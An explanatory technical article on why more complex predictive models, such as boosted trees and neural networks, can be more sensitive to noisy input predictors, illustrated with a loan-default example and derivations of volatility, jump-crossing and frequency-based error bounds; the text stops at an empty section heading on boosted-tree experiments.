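# Why more complex models can be less robust to small changes in their inputs, and how robustness to noisy predictors is measured

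## Predictors, noise and complexity: the basic ideas

A predictive model estimates something unknown about a case from recorded data about it. For example, a bank deciding on a loan might use an applicant's income, debts, age and payment history to estimate the probability of default. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 a year, but a clerk types 51,000. If the model would have returned 8% with the correct income, most lenders would expect something like 7.9% with the wrong one, because the incomes differ by only 2%. Some models do return that, but others return 6% or 11% because the function they have learned has a jump or a narrow bump somewhere between 50,000 and 51,000. Such a model can still have an excellent record on applicants whose data are correct. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study this sensitivity to small input changes under the heading of robustness. The sensitivity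 often, but not always, grows as models become more complex.

### Data, scores and three kinds of model

Income, debts and age are predictors, the input variables a model uses to predict an outcome. Predictors are usually the columns of a table, and many authors call them features or covariates. The outcome here is whether the borrower defaults, and a past borrower's label is the recorded outcome for that borrower.

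To build the model, an analyst randomly splits past cases into training, validation and test sets, a routine that Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe step by step in *Beyond generalization*. The algorithm fits the model to the training data. The analyst uses the validation data to choose settings that the algorithm does not learn itself, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and holds back the test data until the end to estimate how well the finished model will predict outcomes for new applicants. This estimate assumes that new applicants resemble past ones.

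Two scores recur in this field. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared gap between outcome $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$ over $n$ cases:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 .$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often prefer AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Only the order counts, so an error that raised every applicant's predicted risk by two percentage points would leave AUC unchanged. In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) name MSE and AUC as the usual measures. They treat robustness to small input changes as a separate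 property, which a good score on clean test data does not guarantee.

Most of the evidence concerns three families of models. Linear regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results, $\hat y=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_px_p$, so increasing $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $b_1$ for every applicant. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve, which keeps the output between 0 and 1.

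Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) work differently. A decision tree sorts cases by questions such as "is income below 50,500?" and returns one constant for each final group, or leaf. Boosting starts from a constant $\gamma_0$, fits a small tree, computes what is left unexplained (the residuals), fits the next tree to those residuals, and carries on for $M$ rounds. As Cui and colleagues write it, the finished model is

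$$F_M(x)=\gamma_0+\gamma\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(x),$$

where $f_m$ is the $m$-th tree and the learning rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each tree's contribution. The result is a staircase in many dimensions: flat between split points, with a jump at each one. XGBoost is a common implementation.

A feed-forward neural network passes the predictors through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, the network's output has no jumps as the predictors change, but its slope can change in many places. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training data.

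### Where the noise sits

The clerk's mistake is in the input to a model that the bank has already trained. The same mistake in the bank's archive would change the model itself, because the algorithm would learn from it. A third possibility is a wrong label. For example, the archive might list a borrower who repaid in full as a defaulter.

*Distance and Similarity Measures Effect on the Performance of K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2017) separates attribute noise (wrong predictor values) from class noise (wrong labels) and notes that either can affect training data, test data or both. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, publishes data sets that follow this scheme, with attribute noise in the training data only, the test data only, or both, at levels from 5% to 20%. A finding from one arrangement does not carry over to another. For example, according to *Enabling Smart Data*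 (2017), researchers generally consider wrong labels more harmful than wrong predictor values, but they mean harm to learning, and the clerk's slip happens after learning has ended.

Wrong labels affect robustness indirectly, because a flexible model can fit them, leaving bumps in its function. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) distinguishes labels that flip at a fixed rate, labels whose flip rate depends on the true class, and labels whose flip rate depends on the predictors as well. The last type is the most troublesome because the errors concentrate in particular regions of the data.

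A perturbation is a small change that a tester makes to the predictors of a test case after fitting. Its noise size is the standard deviation of the added noise as a share of the predictor's standard deviation. If incomes in the bank's table have a standard deviation of 20,000, a noise size of 5% means errors with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the clerk's slip is a typical error. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, call the noise size the budget.

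### Two things to measure

Once the tester has perturbed an applicant's data and obtained a new prediction $\tilde y_i$, there are two natural comparisons. One is with the original prediction, the other with the truth. Prakash and colleagues point out how they are related:

$$\tilde y_i-y_i=(\tilde y_i-\hat y_i)+(\hat y_i-y_i).$$

The first bracket on the right is the change in the prediction caused by the noise. Aggregated over many cases, it gives the prediction volatility, which can be calculated without knowing who defaulted. The left-hand side gives performance under noise, which combines that change with the error the model already made without noise. For a single applicant, noise can change the prediction and reduce its error, for example if it shifts the predicted default probability from 8% to 7% and the borrower then repays.

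A model can have low volatility and still be useless. If 8% of all applicants default, a model that assigns 8% to everybody has zero volatility at any noise size, but its AUC is 0.5, so it can't help a lender decide whom to lend to. Its mean squared error (0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074) may still look respectable if the rarity of defaults is ignored. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explicitly counts a model as robust even if it does badly in training, provided it does equally badly in testing. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, expect the prediction to respond when the perturbation of an important predictor is large. They consider a model that does not respond to be flat and think it may have missed the pattern in the data.

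High volatility is ambiguous too. If a state guarantee covers loans only to people earning less than 50,500, the bank's risk jumps at that income, and an accurate model's predictions have to jump there as well. Prakash and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to tell such a sharp but systematic transition from instability by looking at volatility alone.

### What "complex" can mean

The oldest measure of a model's complexity is a count, such as its number of parameters. George Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, took this number as one important measure of a model's simplicity. For tree-based models, the corresponding counts are the number of leaves, the depth and the number of trees.

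Parameter counts can mislead, because parameters added in different ways have different effects. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, showed this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They enlarged a tree model either by allowing more leaves per tree or by averaging over more trees. More leaves let the model fit the training data more closely, and past some point this could raise the error on test data, whereas averaging over more trees never did. Similarly, adding boosting rounds could raise the test error of a boosted model, but averaging over more separately boosted models never did. A curve of error against total parameters therefore combines two different processes when the model is enlarged first in one way and then in the other.

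Curth and colleagues proposed a version of an older measure, the effective number of parameters. It applies to models whose prediction is a weighted sum of training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$, which covers linear regression and, with weights that themselves depend on the data, trees and boosted trees. For $n$ training cases and a set of $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the measure is

$$p=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

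For a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the labels of the $k$ most similar of $n$ training cases, the formula gives $n/k$ effective parameters. With 1,000 training cases, the model has 1,000 effective parameters if it copies the single nearest label and 20 if it averages fifty labels. For ordinary linear regression with fewer coefficients than cases, evaluated on the training inputs, the formula gives the number of coefficients. In the tree experiments, averaging over more trees raised the raw parameter count but lowered the effective count.

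The remaining sense of complexity is roughness, which is how much the fitted function jumps, bumps and bends over short distances. This sense matters most for input noise, because a perturbation moves an applicant a short distance in the space of predictors, and the prediction changes by however much the function changes over that distance, regardless of how many parameters the model has. For example, a linear regression with 300 predictors has 301 coefficients but no bumps, although it can be steep, which is a separate problem. A boosted model with a single predictor and a hundred two-leaf trees can rise and fall dozens of times.

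The effective number of parameters is a better guide to roughness than the raw count, but it measures how strongly a prediction depends on individual training labels, while roughness concerns how the prediction responds to a change in the input. The two are often linked. In the nearest-neighbour model, a small change in income may swap one neighbour for another. When $k=1$, the prediction changes to the new neighbour's label, but when $k=50$, the swap replaces only one of the 50 labels being averaged.

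### Bias, variance and fitting the data exactly

The textbook reason for distrusting complexity is the bias-variance trade-off. Write the outcome as $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the training samples the bank might have drawn, the expected squared error at a new input splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\sigma^2 .$$

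Bias is the systematic error of a model too simple to fit $f$. Variance is how much the fitted model would change if the bank had trained it on a different sample of past borrowers. No model can remove $\sigma^2$. In the standard account, extra complexity lowers bias and raises variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. Because variance is measured with the applicant's own data held fixed, it differs from volatility under noisy inputs, although a wiggly function tends to do badly on both.

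The standard account is also not quite right about new cases. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, simulated 100 training cases with five predictors and fitted nearest-neighbour models. Using more neighbours makes such a model simpler, and both variance and bias fell as the number rose from one to about ten. Even the nearest past borrower differs slightly from a new applicant, and an average over several can match the applicant better than any single neighbour.

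A sufficiently complex model can interpolate, meaning that it reproduces every training label, including the random errors. If exactly the same inputs came back with new outcomes, the model would predict them poorly. Curth gives its expected squared error as $2\sigma^2$, with one $\sigma^2$ from the error the model memorised and one from the new outcome. On new inputs, however, some interpolating models predict well, which is known as benign overfitting. Curth prefers "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies harm. She adopts the term "spiked-smooth" for a function that jumps up or down to meet each training label and is smooth in between, where new cases mostly fall. Coarse records weaken this protection. When a bank stores income in bands, for example, different people end up with identical recorded inputs, and new applicants fall on the spikes.

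It is doubtful how far benign overfitting extends to ordinary tables. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) found that many standard deep networks trained on noisy labels fall between the benign and catastrophic extremes. Their error does not explode, but it settles above the best achievable level however much data they get. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the benign results for neural networks are for data with far more dimensions than cases, whereas a loan table may have twenty columns and a hundred thousand rows.

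A model with low average error may still be unstable. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains how replacing one training case can visibly change an interpolating model while barely changing its average error, because the change is mostly in directions that contribute little to that average. Cui and colleagues raised a similar concern about changes to the inputs rather than the training data. In their boosted-tree experiment, complexity looked harmless until they added noise to the test predictors.

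### Who or what chooses the change

Box defined robustness as the property that makes a procedure's answers "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". He was thinking of statistical methods and assumptions such as normally distributed errors, but the definition fits the loan model well enough if the ideal assumption is that the data are correct. Meeting it is demanding because the tester has to find out what errors clerks really make in practice.

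Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the stability of one thing (the target) when another (the modifier) changes, for a stated range of changes and up to a stated tolerance. A claim that a model is robust is very vague without that range and tolerance. For the bank, robustness might mean that predicted risk must move by no more than one percentage point when recorded income is off by up to 2,000.

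The range of changes depends mainly on their source. Random errors occur independently of the model, whereas someone chooses an adversarial perturbation to change the model's prediction. An applicant who discovers that predicted risk drops at an income of 50,500 will report that income and get the lower prediction every time, while a careless clerk's errors would produce it only occasionally. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) therefore distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes, which include both everyday noise and distribution shift. In a distribution shift, the population itself has changed, perhaps because the bank has opened branches in another region or a recession has begun. The model can then go wrong even if every income on file is correct, because people with those incomes no longer default at the old rate.

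## How noise in an input becomes error in a prediction, and why fine detail makes it worse

Mean squared error squares the sum of the model's existing error and the change caused by noise. Expanding that square gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product is worth tracking because it can add to the damage from noise or cancel it, sometimes completely.

Let $x$ be the correct predictor values for a case, $u$ the noise, and $x'=x+u$ the values the model receives. Each predictor is scaled to have standard deviation 1, so the standard deviation of the noise, $s$, is also the noise size. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the predictors and the outcome. The numerical examples were calculated for this report and are not published measurements.

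### The error identity

Write the error on the noisy input as

$$y-f(x')=\big(y-f(x)\big)-\big(f(x')-f(x)\big),$$

then square both sides and average over cases and noise:

$$E\big[(y-f(x'))^2\big]=E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]+E\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]-2E\big[(y-f(x))(f(x')-f(x))\big].$$

The left side is the performance under noise. The right side contains the clean error, the prediction volatility (here a mean square) and a cross term. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any model and any noise, as long as the averages exist.

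The cross term can reduce the total error. Suppose the true default risk of everybody earning about 50,500 is 8%, but the model has a narrow spurious bump there and returns 12%. If an error in the income field moves an applicant off the bump, the prediction falls to the correct 8%. Leaving aside the unpredictable part of the outcome, the clean squared error was $0.04^2=0.0016$, the volatility is another 0.0016, and the cross term is $-0.0032$, so the total is zero. Noise may also move an applicant whose true income is just outside the bump onto it, which makes that prediction worse.

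Averaging over the noise first shows when the cross term disappears. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average outcome of cases with predictors $x$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of $f(x+u)$ over the noise, which is a blurred copy of the model. Because the noise is independent of the outcome, the cross term equals

$$-2E\big[(f^*(x)-f(x))(\bar f(x)-f(x))\big].$$

The cross term is zero if the model is right on average everywhere, so that $f=f^*$, or if blurring leaves the model unchanged, as it does for a straight line. Neither condition holds exactly for boosted trees. Cui and colleagues still omit the term from their decomposition by assuming that the perturbation is independent of the data, and they report that the resulting gap is small.

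### Linear models: the size of the coefficients

In a linear model, noise changes the prediction by $\sum_j b_ju_j$. If the errors in different predictors are uncorrelated and each has standard deviation $s$, the mean square of this sum is

$$E\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]=s^2\sum_j b_j^2 .$$

The average change is zero at every $x$, so the cross term is also zero, and the noisy error is the clean error plus $s^2\sum_j b_j^2$. This holds exactly, even if the noise is large or not bell-shaped, or the linear model is wrong.

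Large coefficients can make a linear model very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. For example, the bank's table might contain income twice, from tax returns and from payslips, in two nearly identical columns. One model gives these columns the weights $(1,1)$ and another gives them $(11,-9)$. For an applicant whose two values are both 0.5, each model returns 1.0. When the two values differ, the models' predictions differ by ten times as much. If the gap between the columns is typically 0.001, the predictions differ by about 0.01, so the models will perform almost equally well on a clean test set.

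If the errors in the two columns are independent, however, the volatility is $2s^2$ for the first model and $(121+81)s^2=202s^2$ for the second. When the noise size $s$ is 0.05, a typical prediction moves by 0.07 in the first model and by 0.71 in the second.

This result depends on the errors in the two columns being independent. If a clerk copies the same wrong income into both columns, both models change by $2u$, and both have a volatility of $4s^2$. The extreme weights raise volatility only when noise makes the columns differ, which never happened in the training data.

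Adding fresh noise to the inputs during training would avoid the weights $(11,-9)$, because the expected training error then includes the penalty $s^2\sum_jb_j^2$. Among pairs of weights that add up to 2, $(1,1)$ has the smallest penalty. Minimizing the training error with this penalty is called ridge regression.

### Smooth models: slope and curvature

A smooth nonlinear model looks like a straight line over short enough distances, but the slope of the line varies from case to case. A Taylor expansion gives

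$$f(x+u)\approx f(x)+\sum_i u_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}u_iu_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

Squaring the change and averaging over uncorrelated noise leaves the squared slope, so the volatility is approximately $s^2E\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $\nabla f$ is the vector of slopes in all predictors. The average change is $\tfrac12 s^2\nabla^2 f$, where $\nabla^2 f$ adds up the second derivatives and measures how much the function bends. Putting this into the cross term gives

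$$\text{noisy error}\approx\text{clean error}+s^2E\|\nabla f\|^2+s^2E\big[(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)\big].$$

In logistic regression, the slope in a predictor with coefficient $b$ is $f(1-f)b$, so it varies with the predicted risk $f$. With $b=1$ and a noise size of 0.05, a typical input error moves a predicted risk of 50% by 1.25 percentage points and a predicted risk of 8% by 0.37 points.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, used this expansion to explain why adding noise to a neural network's inputs during training can improve its predictions on new data. Earlier researchers had already found the extra terms, but minimising the curvature term directly is unsafe because it can be negative without limit.

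Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum. The function that minimises the error with noise differs from the average outcome $f^*$ only by an amount of order $s^2$. The curvature term multiplies that difference by another $s^2$, so it becomes negligible. The remaining term is a penalty on squared slopes, which is a form of Tikhonov regulariser.

(Bishop's printed equation has an extra factor of one half on the curvature term. Direct expansion does not give it, and his own formula for yes-or-no outcomes has no such factor. The slip does not affect the conclusion, since the term vanishes.)

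The argument assumes that the noise is small, has zero mean and is uncorrelated across predictors, that the training set is very large, and that the model is flexible enough to reach $f^*$. The model need not predict each outcome closely. Individual borrowers can still default or repay unpredictably, as long as the errors average out among borrowers with the same predictors.

For yes-or-no outcomes scored by cross-entropy, which assigns a large loss to confident mistakes, Bishop found a similar penalty in which the squared slope is divided by $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted risk. The penalty for the same slope is therefore about 3.4 times as large at a predicted risk of 8% as at 50%.

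Recent papers give other conditions under which only the slope penalty remains. According to *Staying on the Manifold* (2025), the curvature term vanishes when the model interpolates its training data, and training with noise then favours functions that are flat around each training point. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) gives two alternative conditions, that the model is locally linear in the directions of the noise or that its predictions are nearly correct. On this account, the slope penalty alone better approximates the effect of the noise as training converges.

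Sometimes a model cannot match its target exactly. The system in *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) has to reproduce an image from a limited number of bits, so its output never equals its input and the curvature term remains.

All these conditions concern training. They give no guarantee when a tester perturbs new cases for a finished model, because its predictions there may be systematically too high or too low. If the model has a spurious peak, $f$ is above $f^*$ where $f$ bends downwards, so the curvature term is negative and noise adds less error than the slope alone would suggest. If the model is too stiff to reach the top of a true peak, $f$ is below $f^*$ where $f$ bends downwards, so the curvature term is positive and noise adds more error than the slope alone would suggest.

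The expansion also requires the slope to stay roughly constant over the distance that noise moves a case. A neural network whose slope changes abruptly but whose output never jumps still has a volatility close to $s^2E\|\nabla f\|^2$ when the noise is small enough. But a decision tree's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the formula would wrongly give every tree a volatility of zero.

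### Steps: how many cases are close to a jump

In a model with a single predictor and one jump of height $h$ at the point $c$, noise changes the prediction only if it moves a case across $c$. The squared change is then $h^2$, so the volatility is $h^2$ times the probability of a crossing.

A case at distance $t$ below the jump crosses it if $u>t$. If the density of the data near the jump is $p$, adding up the cases below it gives

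$$p\int_0^\infty P(u>t)\,dt .$$

The cases above contribute the corresponding integral for downward errors. Together they come to $pE|u|$, and for normally distributed noise $E|u|=s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80s$. Hence

$$E\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]\approx h^2\,p\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} .$$

This result assumes that the density is nearly constant over the distance the noise covers and that no other jump lies within that distance. For noise with a different distribution, the only change is that its average absolute size replaces $0.80s$.

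Suppose incomes are normally distributed around 50,500, where the density on the rescaled axis is $p\approx0.40$, and the model's risk estimate jumps by five percentage points at that income. At a noise size of 0.05 (errors of about 1,000), the noise moves $0.40\times0.05\times0.80$, or 1.6%, of applicants across the jump. Their estimates change by the full five points and everyone else's stay the same, so the root mean square change of about 0.6 points is not typical of either group.

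The same reasoning works for boundaries in many dimensions. According to *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials* (2009), the chance of crossing is roughly the chance that a case lies close enough to a boundary for a small change in its inputs to carry it across. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share of cases within a small distance $t$ of a smooth boundary is about $2t$ times the data density added up along it. The paper points out that an intricate boundary contributes little if it runs through regions with few cases, while a straight one can contribute a lot if many cases lie close to it. The same is true of trees, so twenty splits among incomes above a million will barely affect the average volatility of a retail lender's model, because few of its cases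 have incomes that high.

The volatility of a jump grows in proportion to $s$ and that of a smooth function in proportion to $s^2$, so halving the noise halves the first and quarters the second. The jumps in fitted trees vary in height and spacing, so whether trees follow this pattern needs to be measured.

A staircase that follows the line $f(x)=x$ and rises by 0.05 every 0.05 units of $x$ has twenty steps per unit, so the formula gives it a volatility of $0.05^2\times20\times0.80s$, or about $0.040s$. At $s=0.01$, the staircase's volatility is about 0.00040, compared with 0.00010 for the line.

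| Noise size | Line of slope 1 | Staircase with steps of 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000040 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00040 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0104 | 1.04 |

For the two larger noise sizes, the table uses an exact calculation because a case can cross several steps and the simple formula no longer applies. Rounding to steps of height $h$ then adds about $h^2/6$ to the line's volatility, and this extra amount levels off while $s^2$ keeps growing. The staircase is therefore most volatile relative to the line when the noise is tiny.

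A tree with more steps can be less volatile. Halving both the height and the spacing of the steps makes the tree more complex, but at $s=0.01$ it cuts the volatility from 0.00040 to 0.00020, because the finer staircase is closer to the line. Volatility depends on the sum of the squared jumps. A function that alternates between 0 and 0.05, switching every 0.05, also has a volatility of 0.00040 at this noise size, although it has no trend.

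The two functions behave differently as the noise grows. On the staircase, crossing two steps doubles the change, but on the alternating function the second crossing undoes the first. At $s=0.1$, the single-step formula implies that a case crosses 1.6 boundaries on average, and it gives a volatility of 0.0040. The true volatility of the alternating function is 0.00125, because a case can end up on the wrong level at most about half the time.

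Neeman (2013), in *Testing surface area with arbitrary accuracy*, gives a general bound for cases spread evenly over a space that wraps around at the edges. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ moves a case into or out of a region with probability at most $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the surface area of the region's boundary. The probability can be lower because a path that crosses the boundary twice ends on the side where it began. For example, the bound is too high by a constant factor for Neeman's "dashed-line" set, whose dashes are much shorter than the noise.

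The formulas for slopes and jumps are both limiting cases of a steep ramp. If a prediction rises by $h$ over a distance $\delta$, the slope is $h/\delta$ and the share of cases on the ramp is $p\delta$. The smooth formula then gives a volatility of $ph^2s^2/\delta$, which is correct when $s$ is much smaller than $\delta$. When $s$ is much larger than $\delta$, the ramp behaves like a jump, and the volatility is $0.80\,ph^2s$. A neural network with very steep ramps can therefore respond to realistic noise almost exactly as a tree does, even though its output has no jumps.

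### When added detail lowers the error under noise

A detail that raises volatility may also make the predictions more accurate. Let $f$ be a model and let $g$ be a component that the analyst might add to it, such as one more boosted tree. The addition changes the noisy error by

$$E\big[(y-f(x')-g(x'))^2\big]-E\big[(y-f(x'))^2\big]=E\big[g(x')^2\big]-2E\big[g(x')(y-f(x'))\big].$$

It lowers the noisy error only if

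$$E\big[g(x')(y-f(x'))\big]>\tfrac12E\big[g(x')^2\big].$$

To reduce the error, the component must line up with what the rest of the model leaves unexplained, and the average product of the two must be more than half the component's mean square. The threshold is half because a correction can overshoot and still reduce the error, as long as it is less than twice the original error. If a prediction is 0.9 points too low and the model adds 2 points, the error grows from 0.9 to 1.1 points. If the prediction is 1.1 points too low, the same addition shrinks the error from 1.1 to 0.9.

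Like the error identity, this condition is exact. Replacing $x'$ with $x$ gives the condition for clean data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar one-half threshold for models moved to a changed environment.

A correctly learned component passes easily on clean data, because its alignment with the truth equals its mean square. Noise leaves the component about the same size but shifts it sideways relative to the truth. A small shift hardly matters if the component varies slowly, but if it varies quickly, the shift puts peaks where there should be troughs.

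### Waves, true and spurious

A wave makes this precise. Suppose the true relationship contains $a\sin(wx)$ and the model has learned it perfectly. Assume that the data spread evenly over many wavelengths, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the rest of the model is linear or consists of waves of other frequencies. The wave has mean square $a^2/2$, with or without noise. Its alignment with the truth falls to

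$$E\big[a\sin(wx')\cdot a\sin(wx)\big]=\frac{a^2}{2}e^{-w^2s^2/2}.$$

The wave lowers the noisy error when $e^{-w^2s^2/2}>\tfrac12$, or equivalently when $ws<\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx1.18$. Since the wavelength is $2\pi/w$, a wave with a wavelength below about $5.3s$ raises the noisy error, even though it matches the true relationship exactly.

With errors of about 1,000 in income, that means patterns that repeat every 5,300 or less:

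| Wavelength | In income | Alignment left under noise | Error reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20s$ | 20,000 | 95% | 90% |
| $10s$ | 10,000 | 82% | 64% |
| $5.3s$ | 5,300 | 50% | about 0 |
| $3s$ | 3,000 | 11% | −78% |
| $2s$ | 2,000 | 1% | −99% |

The last column compares the reduction in noisy error with the reduction on clean data. Waves with a wavelength of $2s$ raise the noisy error by almost as much as they lower the clean error. Choosing components by their error on clean test data would therefore keep these waves, even though they make predictions worse when the inputs are noisy.

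By contrast, noise does little damage to a prediction based on a single true jump in risk, because the risk is constant over a wide range on either side and nearly all applicants stay on their own side. Suppose the risk is at one level below the median income and at a higher level above it, and compare a model that predicts these two levels with one that predicts the midpoint for everybody. If $P$ is the probability that noise carries a case across the jump, the alignment is $1-2P$ of the component's mean square, so the two-level model does better until $P$ exceeds one quarter. For normally distributed incomes, that requires noise larger than the standard deviation of income.

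A wave that noise turns from useful to harmful can still help if it is multiplied by $e^{-w^2s^2/2}$. It then lowers the noisy error at any wavelength, although by very little when the wavelength is short. Training with noisy inputs produces this kind of damping. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that such training replaces the target function with a blurred version, its convolution with the noise density. Blurring a sine wave with normally distributed noise multiplies its height by exactly $e^{-w^2s^2/2}$. The drawback, they note, is that the algorithm has to see many more samples to average over the noise. The damping also suits only one noise size, so it reduces accuracy when the inputs are clean.

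Now suppose that the wave is spurious, meaning that it is absent from the true relationship. It raises the volatility by $a^2(1-e^{-w^2s^2/2})$, which approaches $a^2$ for short wavelengths. But noise doesn't change how much the wave adds to the error, which is $a^2/2$ on both clean and noisy inputs.

The model's error now contains $-a\sin(wx)$, which is correlated with the change in the wave when noise is added. This correlation produces a cross term of $-a^2(1-e^{-w^2s^2/2})$, which exactly cancels the extra volatility. A spurious wave is wrong by the same average amount everywhere, so moving a case from one part of it to another changes the prediction but doesn't make it worse on average. An analyst who measured only volatility would blame the noise for an error that was already visible on clean test data.

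This cancellation depends on the noisy cases being spread over the wave as the clean ones were. The cancellation fails when a spurious component is close to zero wherever there are data and large elsewhere. In the example of the two income columns, the model with weights $(11,-9)$ is the model with weights $(1,1)$ plus the component $g=10(x_1-x_2)$. On clean data $g$ is almost zero because the columns agree. With independent errors it becomes approximately $10(u_1-u_2)$, which has mean square $200s^2$. This accounts for the whole difference between $202s^2$ and $2s^2$.

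A complex model can do well on clean test data and badly on noisy data for two reasons. It may have learned true detail that is too fine for the precision of the inputs, or it may contain false detail in regions of the input space where no clean cases fall. More training data would help with the false detail only if the new cases covered those regions. It would not help with the fine detail, because the model has already learned that correctly.

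### The Gaussian version: degree in place of wavelength

An evenly repeating wave over a uniform distribution is a simplification. For normally distributed predictors, the natural building blocks are the Hermite polynomials $H_1(x)=x$, $H_2(x)=x^2-1$, $H_3(x)=x^3-3x$ and so on. They are uncorrelated under a standard normal distribution, and $H_k$ crosses zero $k$ times, so a higher degree means finer detail.

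Let $Z$ be the true predictor and $X$ its noisy version, both standard normal and jointly normal, with correlation $r$. Lin and colleagues use the known identity

$$E[H_k(Z)\mid X]=r^kH_k(X).$$

A degree-$k$ component computed from the noisy predictor thus has a correlation of $r^k$ with the same component computed from the true predictor. If the model has learned the component correctly, including it lowers the error on noisy inputs exactly when $r^k>\tfrac12$, whatever other degrees the model contains.

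Adding noise to a standard normal predictor raises its variance to $1+s^2$, so the tester has to divide the noisy value by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ to bring it back to the standard scale. The correlation is then

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

At a noise size of 0.2, $r$ is about 0.981, and $r^k$ falls below one half at $k=36$. So components of degree 36 and above make predictions worse, no matter how accurately the model has learned them. The threshold is degree 140 at a noise size of 0.1 and degree 7 at 0.5.

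These figures agree with the wave calculation. In the middle of the distribution, $H_{36}$ oscillates with a wavelength of about 1.05, which is close to $5.3\times0.2=1.06$.

If the tester feeds the noisy value to the model without rescaling it, adding a single component to a constant already does harm from degree 16 at a noise size of 0.2. This happens because high-degree polynomials grow rapidly outside the range of the training data, and noise pushes more cases outside that range. Trees do not have this problem because they return a constant beyond their last split.

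At a noise size of 0.05, the threshold is degree 556. Few analysts would fit a polynomial of that degree, and errors of this size have little effect on a model with one or two gentle bends. A boosted model can be more vulnerable because it can place splits every few hundred in income. Even if the true relationship had detail that repeated at that scale, a bank whose income records are typically wrong by 1,000 could not use it.

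In a model with several noisy predictors, the degrees add up. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ counts as degree 3, and noise in all three inputs multiplies its correlation with the truth by $r^3$. An interaction among many predictors is therefore a kind of fine detail, even if the model is linear in each predictor separately. With noise of size 0.5 in every predictor, a product of seven predictors adds more error than it removes, although each predictor on its own keeps 89% of its correlation.

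Lin and colleagues caution that noise does not turn complicated relationships into linear ones. If the true relationship is purely of degree 2, noise weakens it but does not change its degree, so a linear model would miss it with noisy inputs just as it did with clean ones.

The same algebra also shows what a measurement of volatility can reveal about a model's complexity. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, define noise stability as the average product of a function's outputs on an input and on a correlated noisy copy of it. If $W_k$ is the part of the function's mean square that comes from degree $k$, then

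$$E[f(Z)f(X)]=\sum_k r^kW_k,\qquad E\big[(f(X)-f(Z))^2\big]=2\sum_k(1-r^k)W_k .$$

Degree $k$ contributes to the volatility in proportion to $1-r^k$, which is close to $ks^2/2$ for low degrees and close to 1 for very high ones. A smooth function has most of its weight at low degrees, so its volatility grows in proportion to $s^2$. A function with a jump has weight at infinitely many degrees, and that weight shrinks only slowly as the degree rises, so its volatility grows in proportion to $s$, as the count of boundary crossings did.

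Haris and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. If a function's stability is at least $1-\delta$ of its mean square, then the share of its weight at degree $T$ or higher is at most $\delta/(1-r^T)$. For example, a model that keeps 99% of its mean square at a noise size of 0.2 has at most about 2% of its weight at degree 36 and above. A tester can obtain this bound without looking inside the model. However, the bound assumes normally distributed predictors, which real tables seldom have, and like volatility, it does not distinguish true detail from spurious detail.

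## Boosted trees: an experiment, a decomposition and the effect of regularization

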